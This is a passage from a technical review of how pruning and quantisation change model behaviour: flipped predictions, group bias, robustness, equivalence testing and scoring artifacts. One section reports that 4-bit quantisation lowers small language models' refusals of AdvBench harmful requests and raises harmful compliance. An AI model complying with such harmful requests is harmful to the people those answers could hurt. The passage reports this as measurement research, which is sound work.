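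Their pruning method gradually removes the smallest weights during training, and a removed weight can return if later training makes it large again. The network can therefore adapt to the missing weights, unlike a language model pruned once after training with Wanda or SparseGPT. For quantisation, the researchers trained networks at 32 bits and then rounded the weights to 16 or 8 bits.

The first test looks at whole classes. For each network, it subtracts overall accuracy from accuracy on the class:

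d = accuracy on the class − accuracy on all images

If overall accuracy falls from 77% to 73% while accuracy on one class falls from 80% to 60%, d, the class's accuracy minus overall accuracy, falls from +3 to −13 points. If a class's accuracy falls about as much as overall accuracy, its d stays about the same. Welch's t-test, a standard test for comparing two averages, then checks whether d differs between the dense and pruned networks by more than chance would explain. A class counts as affected if the p-value is 0.05 or lower.

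The second test is for single images. An image is a PIE if the label that the pruned networks most often give it differs from the label that the dense networks most often give it. The test doesn't use the true label, so researchers can find PIEs in unlabelled data, and some PIEs are images on which pruning corrected a mistake.

These are the results for ImageNet's 50,000 test images:

| Networks | Accuracy | Affected classes | PIEs | Dense accuracy on those PIEs |
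|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 76.68% | – | – | – |
| 30% sparsity | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 | 26.21% |
| 50% sparsity | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 | 28.74% |
| 70% sparsity | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 | 32.06% |
| 90% sparsity | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 | 39.81% |
| 16-bit | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 | – |
| 8-bit, dynamic range | 76.10% | 144 | 2,193 | – |
| 8-bit, fixed point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 | – |

At 50% sparsity, overall accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, yet accuracy on 170 classes changed by significantly more or less than the average. Some of these classes gained, but the average loss was much larger than the average gain. At 90% sparsity, the loss of overall accuracy was no longer negligible, and nearly two-thirds of the classes were affected. Pruning had much less effect on CIFAR-10, where 90% sparsity affected two classes and produced 216 PIEs among 10,000 images. Hooker and colleagues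 suspect that even the pruned network had enough weights for such a simple task.

Quantisation did less damage than heavy pruning. An 8-bit weight takes a quarter of the space of a 32-bit one, so the fairest comparison is with a network that has lost about three-quarters of its weights. Pruning 70% of the weights affected 372 classes, while the two 8-bit methods affected 119 and 144.

### Disagreement that pruning did not cause

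The result for 16-bit rounding casts doubt on the raw PIE counts. Accuracy fell only from 76.68% to 76.65%, a net loss of about 15 correct classifications in 50,000 images. Yet the comparison produced 2,019 PIEs, more than pruning to 30% did.

Random variation in training probably explains most of these PIEs. Hooker and colleagues report training a separate set of networks independently for each setting, so the 16-bit networks differ from the dense ones in their starting weights as well as their precision. Suppose any newly trained dense network has a 55% chance of labelling an image "canoe" and a 45% chance of labelling it "paddle". Two sets of 30 such networks will have different most common labels about 41% of the time. If the chances are 70% and 30%, this happens only about 2% of the time. Images on which the networks are almost evenly split can therefore become PIEs without any compression.

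Hooker and colleagues don't report a direct control, which would compare two independent sets of 30 dense networks. The nearest substitute is the 16-bit comparison, which suggests a background level of about 2,000 PIEs on ImageNet. Against that background, pruning to 30% or 50% sparsity adds few PIEs or none, while pruning to 90% adds roughly 3,100.

The class test should also flag about 50 of the 1,000 classes by chance at a threshold of 0.05, even if compression affects every class equally. Hooker and colleagues mention no correction for this. The 58 classes flagged for 16-bit rounding and the 68 for 30% sparsity are close to what chance would produce. The 372 and 637 flagged at higher sparsities are far above it, so the main finding still holds for heavy pruning.

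Hooker and colleagues also conclude that PIEs are harder than other images, because dense networks classify only 39.81% of the PIEs found at 90% sparsity correctly, compared with 76.75% of all test images. Part of this gap follows from the definition. An image is a PIE when the dense networks' most common label differs from the pruned networks' most common label, so at most one of the two can be correct. If each set of networks is scored by its most common label, the average of their accuracies on PIEs therefore can't exceed 50%, however easy the images are.

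Dense networks correctly classify 26% of the PIEs found at 30% sparsity and 40% of those found at 90%. Light pruning mostly changes predictions on images that the dense networks already got wrong, while heavy pruning affects more images that they got right.

PIEs don't account for all the lost accuracy either. At 90% sparsity, a pruned network gets about 2,040 fewer images right on average than a dense one. The dense networks get about 2,045 of the 5,136 PIEs right, so PIEs could explain the whole loss only if the pruned networks got almost every one of them wrong. Some of the loss must come from images whose most common label stayed the same even though fewer of the 30 networks chose it.

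### Mislabelled and ambiguous images

To find out what the PIEs had in common, Hooker and colleagues asked 85 volunteers to describe 1,230 ImageNet pictures, without telling them which were PIEs.

| Property of the picture | PIEs | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| The official label is wrong or the picture does not show enough to confirm it | 20.05% | 8.90% |
| Several objects, so that more than one label may fit | 59.15% | 39.53% |
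| The class closely resembles others | 43.55% | 8.90% |
| Drawing, sculpture or other abstract form | 5.76% | 3.43% |
| Blur, overlaid text, black and white, or similar | 13.72% | 14.37% |

The first two rows weaken the claim that pruned networks forget. If a picture shows a canoe and a paddle and the official label is "canoe", a network that switches to "paddle" is marked wrong even though it may recognise objects as well as before. If the official label is wrong, the switch may be an improvement. Hooker and colleagues suggest that some of the extra weights in large networks may be compensating for problems that cleaner data would solve.

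The third row is better evidence of a real loss, because telling a rock crab from a fiddler crab takes skill. Images that require such fine distinctions are almost five times as common among PIEs as among other images. The last row doesn't support the claim in the paper's summary that PIEs tend to be of lower quality.

### Damaged and misleading pictures

Another test, ImageNet-C, avoids the problem of ambiguous labels by comparing the same pictures with and without damage. It adds artificial noise, blur, fog and similar effects to ImageNet's test images. If pruning made a network fail on only a few borderline cases, its accuracy should fall about as much on these images as on clean ones.

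| Test images | Dense | 90% sparsity | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.68% | 72.60% | 5% |
| Brightness changed | 69.49% | 64.12% | 8% |
| Fog | 56.21% | 50.36% | 10% |
| Gaussian noise | 45.43% | 32.88% | 28% |
| Shot noise | 43.82% | 30.80% | 30% |
| Impulse noise | 42.23% | 25.29% | 40% |

Pruning to 90% sparsity caused a larger relative drop in accuracy on every type of damaged image than on clean images, and by far the largest on images with noise. The extra loss was much smaller at 70% sparsity, where accuracy fell by 2% on clean images and those with altered contrast, and by 10% on those with impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels.

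The researchers also tested the networks on ImageNet-A, an existing set of 7,500 unaltered photographs chosen because they mislead classifiers. Accuracy fell from 0.89% in the dense networks to 0.36% at 90% sparsity, a relative loss of 60% but a difference of only about 40 photographs. The fall from 7.56% to 4.47% in top-five accuracy, which counts a photograph as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses, is more reliable.

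### Faces and sensitive attributes

If pruning mainly harms rare cases, it may also harm people who are rare in the training data. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) tested this with the blond-hair task in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*. CelebA labels each person as male or not and as young or not. Blond men make up 0.85% of its training pictures, while blond people not labelled male make up 14%. The table shows how pruning 95% of the weights changed error rates.

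| Group | All errors | Non-blond people labelled blond | Blond people missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5.30% → 6.61% | 2.73% → 3.08% | 22.03% → 29.57% |
| Male | 2.37% → 2.95% | 0.93% → 1.39% | 62.65% → 67.92% |
| Not male | 7.15% → 8.92% | 4.12% → 4.39% | 19.09% → 26.78% |
| Young | 5.17% → 6.23% | 2.59% → 2.67% | 21.35% → 28.57% |
| Not young | 5.73% → 7.78% | 3.18% → 4.32% | 24.47% → 33.13% |
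| Male and not young | 2.50% → 3.73% | 1.12% → 2.25% | 66.87% → 71.53% |

Hooker and colleagues emphasise the middle column of error rates. The rate at which networks wrongly labelled men as blond rose by 50%, compared with 6% for women, and for older men it doubled. These rates were low to begin with, so the absolute increase was 0.46 percentage points for men and 0.27 for women.

In the other columns, by contrast, the share of blond people the networks missed rose more for women than for men, both relatively (40% against 8%) and in percentage points (7.7 against 5.3). Total errors rose by almost the same proportion for both sexes, between 24% and 25%. Whether pruning made the classifier more unfair to men or to women therefore depends on which error matters.

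The evidence on age is more consistent. Total errors rose by 36% for older people and 21% for younger ones, and both kinds of error were worse for older people. The paper also lists rates for young and older women, but these are identical to the rates for all young and all older people. They must be a mistake, because they are incompatible with the higher error rate for women as a whole.

Accuracy on CelebA's PIEs stayed between 50% and 53% at sparsities from 30% to 90%, little better than guessing between the two possible answers. Rare attributes were nonetheless over-represented among the PIEs, so the affected images are not a random sample. Pruning to 90% sparsity produced 3,229 PIEs, about eight times as many as 8-bit quantisation, which produced 404 or 414 depending on the method.

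The study proposes PIEs, which it renames compression identified exemplars, as a tool for auditors who have no labels for age or sex. It adds a score that ranks every image by how far the networks' votes moved:

distance = Σ |number of dense networks choosing the label − number of compressed networks choosing it|

The sum runs over all the labels. If the votes move from 16–14 to 14–16, the distance is 4. If all 30 networks change their answer, it is 60. The original definition treats both images as PIEs, so the score better identifies images that compression strongly affected. An auditor would still need to train many networks to calculate it, which is impractical for a large language model.

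### Why small groups can lose more

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, offer a mathematical explanation. They define a group's excessive loss R(a) as the increase in the model's error on group a after pruning. If Δ is the change that pruning makes to the weights, then

R(a) ≤ ‖gₐ‖ · ‖Δ‖ + ½ λₐ · ‖Δ‖² + smaller terms

Here gₐ is the gradient, or slope, of the group's error, and λₐ is the largest curvature of that error. Both are properties of the dense model. The size of Δ is the same for every group, so error can rise more in groups with steeper slopes or greater curvature.

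Small groups tend to have steeper slopes because of how training ends. Training stops improving the average error when the pulls of the different groups on the weights cancel out. With two groups of 900 and 100 people, this requires

900 · g₁ + 100 · g₂ = 0

so the small group's gradient must be nine times as large as the large group's. The weights are near the best setting for the majority and further from the best setting for the minority.

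Curvature depends partly on how confident the model's predictions are. In a two-class problem, where f is the probability the model gives to one class, the bound on λₐ contains the factor f(1 − f). This factor is 0.25 when both classes have a probability of 50% and about 0.01 when one has a probability of 99%. A small change to the weights can change the model's predictions for examples near the decision boundary, where two answers have similar probabilities.

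Tran and colleagues tested the theory on networks that classify ethnicity from the face photographs in UTKFace. As pruning increased, accuracy stayed stable or even rose for White people, who made up 42% of the sample. It fell drastically for the group called "Others", which made up 7% and had lower accuracy and larger gradients from the start.

This explanation is limited because the inequality gives only an upper bound on the loss and is most accurate for small changes to the weights, whereas removing 90% of them is a large change. In the main experiment, the network also had to predict ethnicity, the same attribute that defined the groups. "Others" is a mixed category that may be hard to recognise for reasons other than its size.

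As a remedy, Tran and colleagues retrain the network while requiring each group's average error to equal the overall average. In one experiment at 90% sparsity, this cut the accuracy gap between the best and worst age groups from 13.4 to 5 percentage points, but also cut overall accuracy from 55.9% to 47.2%. At 70% sparsity, the gap grew slightly with the remedy, from 15.2 to 16.3 points. Pruning doesn't always widen the gap. Without the remedy, it was 17.9 points at 30% sparsity and 13.4 at 90%.

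### Better pruning and corrections for uncertain cases

Some of the harm pruning does to face classification may come from how the networks were trained and pruned. In *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023) returned to CelebA and trained networks on it for longer. They chose which weights to prune by ranking them across the whole network instead of removing the same share from each layer. Most of their networks learned all 40 CelebA attributes together, including smiling, wavy hair and wearing a necktie.

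Average accuracy rose from 90.4% in the dense networks to 91.5% at 99% sparsity. To measure bias, the researchers asked whether a network exaggerates links that exist in the data:

bias amplification = group's share of predicted cases − group's share of true cases

If women are 60% of the people with wavy hair but 65% of those the network labels as having it, the value is 0.05. This measure barely rose until sparsity reached 90–95%. Beyond that it rose more clearly, even though accuracy stayed high.

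The training task affected bias amplification more than moderate pruning did. Dense networks trained only to recognise oval faces had a bias amplification of 0.15 with respect to sex, compared with 0.04 for those trained on all the attributes together. Pruning hardly changed the 0.15 figure. Hooker and colleagues trained their CelebA networks on a single attribute, so their dense networks may already have relied heavily on links between hair colour and sex.

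Pruning also made the jointly trained networks less confident in their answers. The share of predictions with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 roughly doubled between the dense networks and those at 99.5% sparsity. Because the dense networks had been overconfident, this shrank the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 5.4 to 1.3 percentage points. But the pruned networks also underpredicted uncommon attributes more than the dense ones did. Dense networks gave the less common answer 90% as often as it was true, and the sparsest networks 81% as often.

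The PIEs came disproportionately from images the dense network was already uncertain about. This fits both Tran and colleagues' theory and the simpler explanation that near-ties flip by chance. In a doctoral thesis that includes this work, *On the Utility and Effects of Efficiency in Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), Iofinova attributes the increase in bias largely to greater uncertainty in marginal cases.

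Iofinova and colleagues tried two corrections. The first adjusts the probability threshold for assigning each attribute, so that the network assigns it as often as it occurs in a separate set of images. This correction uses no information about sex or age, yet it almost eliminated bias amplification at sparsities up to 90%. It takes little enough effort to be worth trying on any pruned classifier.

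The second correction replaces the pruned network's answers on the images the dense model was least certain about. With human labels for the most uncertain 5%, average bias amplification at 99.5% sparsity fell by 23%, and with labels for 10% it fell by 35%. Using the dense model's answers instead of human labels also helped. The researchers made these replacements on the test images themselves, so the method suits a system with a known list of difficult inputs but can't correct answers to new ones.

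### Pruning methods that improve robustness

Hooker and colleagues' results on damaged images don't hold for every kind of pruning. In *A Winning Hand*, Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021) compared six pruning methods on five network designs, at sparsities from 50% to 95%. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on a version of it with 15 types of damage.

Two conventional pruning methods made the networks less robust, especially at high sparsity. One prunes a trained network and then trains it a little more. The other is the gradual method that Hooker and colleagues used, so the two studies agree about the method they both tested.

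Two other methods, known as rewinding, moderately improved accuracy on both clean and damaged images. Both alternate pruning with full retraining, and one is essentially the procedure that Jin and colleagues studied. Diffenderfer and colleagues do not report results for a dense network trained for the same total time, so the extra training could explain the better robustness.

That explanation doesn't work for the last two methods, which gave the largest gains. Instead of training the weights, they start from a large network with random weights and search for connections to delete until the remaining ones classify images well. Accuracy on clean images was sometimes slightly below the dense network's, but accuracy on damaged images was notably higher. In a separate test with regular patterns of noise, one such network at 80% sparsity had an error rate up to 50 percentage points lower than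 the dense network's, while conventional pruning raised the error rate by as much as 10 points.

Sparsity alone therefore does not make a network fragile. But the methods that improved robustness either repeat the full training several times or build a network from random weights. Neither is practical for compressing a finished language model with billions of weights.

### Pruned text classifiers

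Experiments from 2025 extend the study of PIEs to text, using two kinds of classifier, BERT and a BiLSTM. BERT is an early transformer with about 110 million weights. The BiLSTM is an older design that reads text in both directions, and the version used here has only about 650,000 weights. The texts are IMDB film reviews, Reuters news articles, abstracts of computer science papers (AAPD), and sentence pairs from SNLI, where the task is to say whether one sentence follows from the other. The experiments use eight pruning procedures, with 30 networks for each setting.

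The table shows results after removing the smallest half of the weights the method can prune, in three rounds with retraining after each. For BERT, this is 39% of all weights. Reuters and AAPD texts can have several topics, so their scores are macro F1, which reflects both missed and wrongly assigned topics and counts rare topics as much as common ones.

| Classifier | Texts | All texts, dense → pruned | PIEs, dense → pruned |
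|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | IMDB | 93.2% → 87.3% | 80.0% → 20.0% |
| BERT | SNLI | 90.1% → 87.5% | 64.8% → 28.7% |
| BERT | Reuters | 83.6% → 83.4% | 59.6% → 55.5% |
| BERT | AAPD | 57.8% → 54.6% | 53.2% → 48.4% |
| BiLSTM | IMDB | 87.9% → 88.7% | 34.2% → 65.8% |
| BiLSTM | SNLI | 77.8% → 74.6% | 37.9% → 49.6% |
| BiLSTM | Reuters | 73.1% → 74.7% | 45.2% → 52.1% |
| BiLSTM | AAPD | 46.8% → 42.1% | 43.2% → 37.5% |

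BERT did worse on its PIEs after pruning in all four cases. The contrast looks extreme on IMDB because reviews are either positive or negative, so exactly one of the two majority answers is right for every PIE and the two scores must add up to 100%. Four-fifths of BERT's changed answers on IMDB went from right to wrong, while about two-thirds of the BiLSTM's went from wrong to right.

The BiLSTM's result on SNLI shows another weakness of the method. Average accuracy fell by 3.2 points, yet the pruned networks did better than the dense ones on the PIEs. This is probably because the method identifies PIEs by comparing the majority votes of 30 networks, while average accuracy is based on each network's own score. Voting can cancel out individual networks' mistakes, but someone who uses a pruned model normally runs a single copy and doesn't get this benefit.

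Rare categories were again overrepresented among PIEs. In the Reuters data, the most common topic accounted for a much smaller share of PIEs than of all articles. The pattern was weaker in AAPD. PIEs were also concentrated among the training texts that most influenced what the model learned, where useful rare examples should be found according to Feldman's theory.

As pruning gets heavier, the changed predictions look less like near-ties and more like lost ability. For BERT on SNLI, the dense networks were right on 53% of the PIEs at the lightest pruning level and 79% at the level where 90% of the prunable weights were removed. Between those levels, the pruned networks' accuracy on the PIEs fell from 40% to 15%.

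## How to test whether a compressed model still behaves like the original

Hooker and colleagues needed 30 networks per setting to find PIEs, but compressed language models are easier to test. A compressed language model is usually made from the dense model's trained weights, so researchers can ask both models the same questions and count the answers that change.

### Changed answers behind a stable score

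Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, counted "flips", answers that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, but not changes from one wrong answer to another. The table shows their results on MMLU, a set of four-option questions on academic subjects. Each cell gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, then the share of answers that changed. LLM.int8() is a widely used 8-bit method that rounds activations as well as weights.

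| Chat model | Dense accuracy | GPTQ, 8-bit | LLM.int8(), 8-bit | GPTQ, 4-bit | AWQ, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 47.21% | +0.08 / 0.60% | −0.30 / 4.15% | −0.58 / 8.26% | −0.62 / 7.50% |
| Llama-2 13B | 53.54% | +0.07 / 0.43% | −0.10 / 3.35% | −0.14 / 6.49% | −0.15 / 6.36% |
| Llama-2 70B | 63.17% | −0.01 / 0.26% | −0.55 / 3.32% | −0.45 / 4.26% | −0.76 / 4.05% |
| Yi 34B | 74.89% | +0.03 / 1.05% | +0.05 / 2.51% | −1.71 / 7.05% | −0.68 / 4.47% |

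With 4-bit GPTQ, Llama-2 13B lost 0.14 points of accuracy, but 6.49% of its answers changed. 8-bit GPTQ serves as a control. It rounds the weights more finely and changed at most about 1% of answers, so larger figures such as 6.49% are not just noise from running the test twice.

Pruning had a similar effect. When Dutta and colleagues pruned Llama-2 13B with Wanda, its MMLU accuracy barely changed, but the share of changed answers rose steadily with sparsity. The share also rose almost linearly as they removed more of the model's last layers.

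Gains and losses in correct answers nearly cancel, even though each question has three wrong options and only one right one, because the original model was closer to choosing another option when it was wrong. Llama-2 70B's first choice led its second by an average of 0.76 in probability when it was right, but only 0.43 when it was wrong. A 4-bit version therefore changed only 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones, and about half of the changed wrong answers became right. Overall, 3.2% of the questions went from right to wrong and 2.4% went from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by only 0.8 points.

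Perplexity can hide changes in the same way, because it is calculated from an average over tokens. Dutta and colleagues added random noise to the log-probabilities of Llama-2 13B. Perplexity stayed at 5.70, but the share of tokens the model predicted correctly fell from 61.3% to 58.2% with mild noise and to 21.5% with heavy noise. They note that compression may not act exactly like random noise.

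### Whether the changes do harm

A changed answer is weak evidence about a model's ability if the model was almost evenly split between two options. Changes matter more when the model has to write several steps, since an early change can alter everything after it. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 8-bit quantisation lowered the accuracy of the base version of Llama-2 70B only from 54.6% to 54.3%, but 14.3% of its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

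Dutta and colleagues also tested longer answers with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4 marked out of ten. The chat version of Llama-2 70B scored 7.43 before quantisation and between 6.80 and 7.23 after it, depending on the method. But one quantised version of the 13B model scored 0.35 points higher than the original, which the researchers attributed to noise in GPT-4's marking. Noise of that size could also explain the smaller of the 70B model's losses.

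A count of changes does not show whether the model got better or worse. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) studied 802 altered copies of 19 open models, including copies pruned by magnitude, with Wanda, with SparseGPT and by removing layers. Felicio gave each copy and its dense original the same preceding text and checked whether the most probable next token changed. Changed tokens don't always lead to changed answers.

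Two pruned versions of Gemma-3-4B, an open model from Google, differed from the original in their top token at nearly the same rate on GSM8K. But magnitude pruning cut accuracy by 33.3 points, while Wanda raised it by 4.8. A researcher who measured only how often the top token changed would have judged the two versions about equally good.

Felicio also looked for a measure of distance between models that readers can compare across papers. The best candidate was total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the dense model gives two tokens 60% and 40% and the compressed model gives them 45% and 55%, the total variation is 0.15. Over many tokens, the share of changed top tokens was typically 1.05 times the average total variation.

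Papers more often report KL divergence, which also measures the distance between probabilities. It ranks compressed versions of one model correctly if they are all tested on the same text. But across different models and texts, KL divergence was smaller for the version with more changes in 11% of comparisons, compared with 1% for total variation.

### The public record

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) uses published answers to individual questions from 1,707 pairs of test results. Each pair compares a quantised model with its original on the same task, and the models range from 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters. The median share of answers that changed was 12.0%, about five times the 2.2-point median difference in accuracy.

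In 145 pairs the two accuracies were exactly equal, but in 128 of these the models got different questions right. The most extreme case was a test of 198 questions on which 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right.

The factor of five is specific to these tests rather than a constant of quantisation, because chance differences in accuracy shrink as tests get longer. If 12% of answers change and each change is equally likely to help or harm, the median difference in accuracy would be about 1.7 points on a test of 200 questions and 0.2 points on a test of 10,000. The percentage of answers changed would then be about 7 times the difference in accuracy on the shorter test and 50 times on the longer one, even though compression changed the same share of answers in both.

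Newer quantised models changed fewer of the original models' answers. The median share of changed answers was 13.7% among older, volunteer-made versions and 4.8% among recent releases from one vendor. The two groups also differ in their models and tasks, so better methods may explain only part of the improvement.

### Testing for equivalence

A short test can detect only large differences, so failing to find a difference does not show that two models are equivalent. In an equivalence test, the researcher assumes that the accuracies differ by at least some margin and looks for evidence against that assumption. The researcher chooses the margin in advance, for example 2 percentage points, and calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy. The models pass if the whole interval lies between −2 and +2 percentage points.

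The number of questions needed depends on how often the models disagree. Each question contributes +1 if only the compressed model is right, −1 if only the other model is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. If the models are equally accurate, the variance of these values is the disagreement rate p, and the standard error over n questions is √(p/n). Singh's planning formula makes the margin m equal to 1.645 + 0.842 standard errors, which gives

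n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · p / m²

Singh applies this to two 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. One was made with GPTQ and the other with AWQ, so the example compares two compressed models and not a compressed model with its original. Their accuracies on 1,000 GSM8K questions were 74.28% and 73.70%, but they disagreed on 17.66% of the questions. For a margin of 2 points,

n = 6.183 × 0.1766 / 0.02² ≈ 2,730

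The test therefore had far too few questions to show equivalence within 2 points. A 1-point margin would require about 10,900 questions, four times as many as a 2-point margin.

Even 2,730 questions are too few for Singh's stated purpose, an 80% chance of passing when the models are truly equal. The value 0.842 gives that chance for a test against a single limit. An equivalence test has to rule out a difference in both directions, and with 2,730 questions the chance of doing so is only about 60%. Using the correct value for 80%, 1.282, raises the requirement to about 3,780 questions.

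The next table applies both values to typical disagreement rates between quantised models and their originals, again with a 2-point margin.

| Benchmark | Typical disagreement | Questions, Singh's formula | Questions for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 14.0% | 2,164 | about 3,000 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 9.2% | 1,416 | about 1,960 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.7% | 1,184 | about 1,640 |
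| GPQA (advanced science) | 4.8% | 749 | about 1,040 |
| HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | 4.5% | 695 | about 960 |

GPQA is harder than MMLU but needs about a third as many questions, because quantisation changes fewer of its answers. Testing both models on the same questions also greatly reduces the number needed. If a researcher treated the two MMLU scores as coming from separate samples, Singh's formula would require 7,727 questions. All these figures assume that the models are equally accurate. If the true difference is 1 point, it is only 1 point away from a 2-point margin, and the test needs several times as many questions.

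Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, taken from research papers, model cards and vendors' documents. None stated a margin in advance or came with the individual answers for the relevant tasks. Five gave too little information to assess. Of the other 11, ten had used enough questions for a 2-point margin according to Singh's formula, with disagreement rates estimated from the public record. The corrected formula raises the number of questions required in every case by nearly 40%, so some of those ten might not have used enough. Outsiders can't check the claims without the individual answers, though the audit doesn't show that any claim is false.

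A single compressed copy may also be unrepresentative. Singh compressed four models with GPTQ and AWQ, using five samples of calibration text from the same collection of web pages, and tested each compressed model on MMLU and GSM8K. In five of the eight pairings of model and benchmark, the method that scored higher depended on the sample. Wanda and SparseGPT also rely on calibration text, so a ranking of pruning methods based on one sample may not hold for another.

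### Errors that change with compression

All these calculations depend on correct scoring. When Singh changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from a model's text, accuracy on the same GSM8K output rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, explain when a refusal detector's errors distort a comparison. Suppose a model refuses 60% of harmful requests both before and after compression. The detector recognises 90% of the original model's refusals but only 80% of the compressed model's, because their wording has changed. The measured refusal rate falls from 54% to 48%, although the model refuses as often as before. If the detector had recognised 80% of refusals in both cases, it could have made a real difference look smaller but could not have created a false one.

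Researchers tested eight models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters in three forms: the 16-bit original, an 8-bit version made with LLM.int8() and a 4-bit version in NF4 format. One test was HaluEval, in which the model chooses between a correct answer and a hallucinated one. For SmolLM2-1.7B, the measured effect of 4-bit quantisation depended on the scoring rule.

| How the 2,000 HaluEval questions were scored | Change in accuracy |
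|---|---|
| Probability of each answer's text, averaged over its tokens | +9.8 points |
| Probability of each answer's text, summed over its tokens | +0.8 points |
| Probability of the letter A or B, correct answer always first | −13.6 points |
| Probability of the letter, averaged over both orders | −7.3 points |

All the changes except the second were statistically significant. With the same model and questions, a researcher could therefore report that quantisation made the model better, worse or no different at rejecting hallucinations.

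The letter scores partly measure a preference for one answer position. SmolLM2-135M scored 97.5% when the correct answer always came first and 0.5% when it always came second. When scored on the text of the answers, it got 47.6%, about the same as guessing. Quantising to 4 bits changed how often each of the eight models chose the first option, by up to 11 percentage points.

But position doesn't explain everything. When Abbas and colleagues averaged the letter scores over different orders of the options, the changes they measured were still almost unrelated to those from text scoring. They recommend text scoring for small models, with more than one way of adjusting for answer length. They found six significant 4-bit changes on HaluEval with the first rule in the table, but none is secure by that standard, because none remained significant in the same direction under both of the other text-scoring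 rules they tried.

### Refusals and harmful answers

Abbas and colleagues also gave the models 520 harmful requests from a set called AdvBench. Their first refusal detector searched the opening 200 characters of each response for 30 phrases such as "I can't". It missed refusals written with a curly apostrophe and those that came after a long introduction. The researchers fixed both problems and had two people label 100 responses to check the automatic methods.

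After 4-bit quantisation, the refusal rate measured by the corrected detector fell by 4.7 percentage points. Based on the human labels, the refusal rate actually fell by about 3.6 points, and harmful compliance rose by 2.6. The other lost refusals became harmless answers. Using a better safety classifier to extend the human labels to all the responses, the researchers estimated that harmful compliance rose by 3.0 points. The rise in harmful compliance was therefore about half to two-thirds as large as the fall in refusals measured by the detector.

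The direction of this result is more certain than its size. To extend the human labels to all the responses, Abbas and colleagues sorted the responses into four groups by how the keyword detector and a safety classifier had classified them, then applied the human results for each group to both the dense and quantised models. This assumes that compression does not change the automatic methods' errors within a group, but the study set out to examine whether it does. If the share of harmful answers in every group were 2.6 percentage points lower after quantisation, the estimated rise would disappear, and the labelled sample is too small to rule this out.

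### Answers that depend on other prompts

Software often runs several prompts through a model in a batch and pads the shorter ones to the same length. With LLM.int8(), an 8-bit quantisation method, both the grouping and the padding can change the model's answers. Abbas and colleagues rearranged the batches for six models and found that 0.8–6.4% of the 8-bit choices on HaluEval changed, compared with at most 0.6% for the 16-bit originals. Rearranging the batches changed 57–119% as many answers as quantisation itself did, depending on the model. Padding alone changed 2.2–5.6% of the 8-bit choices in the three models they tested for this.

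Rounding activations to 8 bits causes this, because it can turn tiny numerical differences into different choices. Batching may therefore explain some of the changed answers that Dutta and colleagues attribute to LLM.int8(). NF4 rounds only the weights, and rearranging the batches changed at most 0.4% of its choices. A pruned model that keeps 16-bit activations should be similarly stable, although Abbas and colleagues did not test one.

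Averages are more reliable than individual answers here. When the researchers shuffled the prompts, only 4% of the 8-bit SmolLM2-1.7B's responses to the harmful requests stayed identical, but its measured refusal rate rose by similar amounts, 9.2 points in one order and 10.0 in the other.

### Confidence calibration

Confidence calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and has nothing to do with calibration text. A model that is 90% confident should be right nine times in ten. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts the answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

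ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) · |accuracy in the group − average confidence in the group|

If a model gives every answer with 90% confidence and gets 70% right, its ECE is 0.20.

Abbas and colleagues found no consistent effect of quantisation on expected calibration error (ECE). Of 80 comparisons, 11 showed a change larger than sampling error would normally produce, compared with about four expected by chance. Six of the 11 were improvements. The largest increase in error, 0.154, came from SmolLM2-135M on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. This model could barely tell right answers from wrong ones even before quantisation. Quantisation reduced its share of "yes" answers from 58% to 19%, although "yes" was correct 62% of the time. Once the researchers corrected for this shift, the ECE was slightly better than before quantisation.

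Singh and Abbas and colleagues both studied quantisation, but some comparable measurements exist for pruned models. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 attention layers from five models with four to eight billion parameters. Accuracy often held up while confidence calibration got worse, and ECE sometimes fluctuated considerably as they removed more layers. By contrast, pruning reduced overconfidence in the image classifiers that Iofinova and colleagues studied.

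Some of these changes may be shifts towards one answer, like the one on BoolQ. On SST-2, a test of whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, Llama-2 7B scored 49.4% before pruning and 49.1% after eight attention layers were removed. Its accuracy was stable because it was already no better than guessing. In such a case, a change in ECE is weak evidence of what pruning removed.

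Developers can recalibrate a pruned model, but this doesn't restore lost knowledge. *Calibration-Preserving Pruning* (Shihab, Habib and Mondal, 2026) used a method that returns a set of possible labels instead of a single answer. The method finds the score threshold that would have included the right label for about 90% of 1,024 separate examples, then returns every label that passes this threshold for a new input. The right label is then in the set about 90% of the time, however badly pruning has damaged the model, though a damaged model needs larger sets to reach that rate.

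Shihab and colleagues pruned half the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B and tested it on DBpedia-14, which has 14 categories. For each text, the pruned model produced a set of labels meant to include the right one 90% of the time. These sets averaged 11.2 labels with Wanda and 10.1 with SparseGPT. Random sets would need 12.6 labels to meet the same target, so the Wanda-pruned model's sets were only slightly more useful than random ones. The Wanda-pruned model met the 90% target, but its single best guess was right only 31% of the time.

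### Checks for a sound comparison

Someone who wants to replace a dense model with a compressed one can avoid most of these problems with the following steps:

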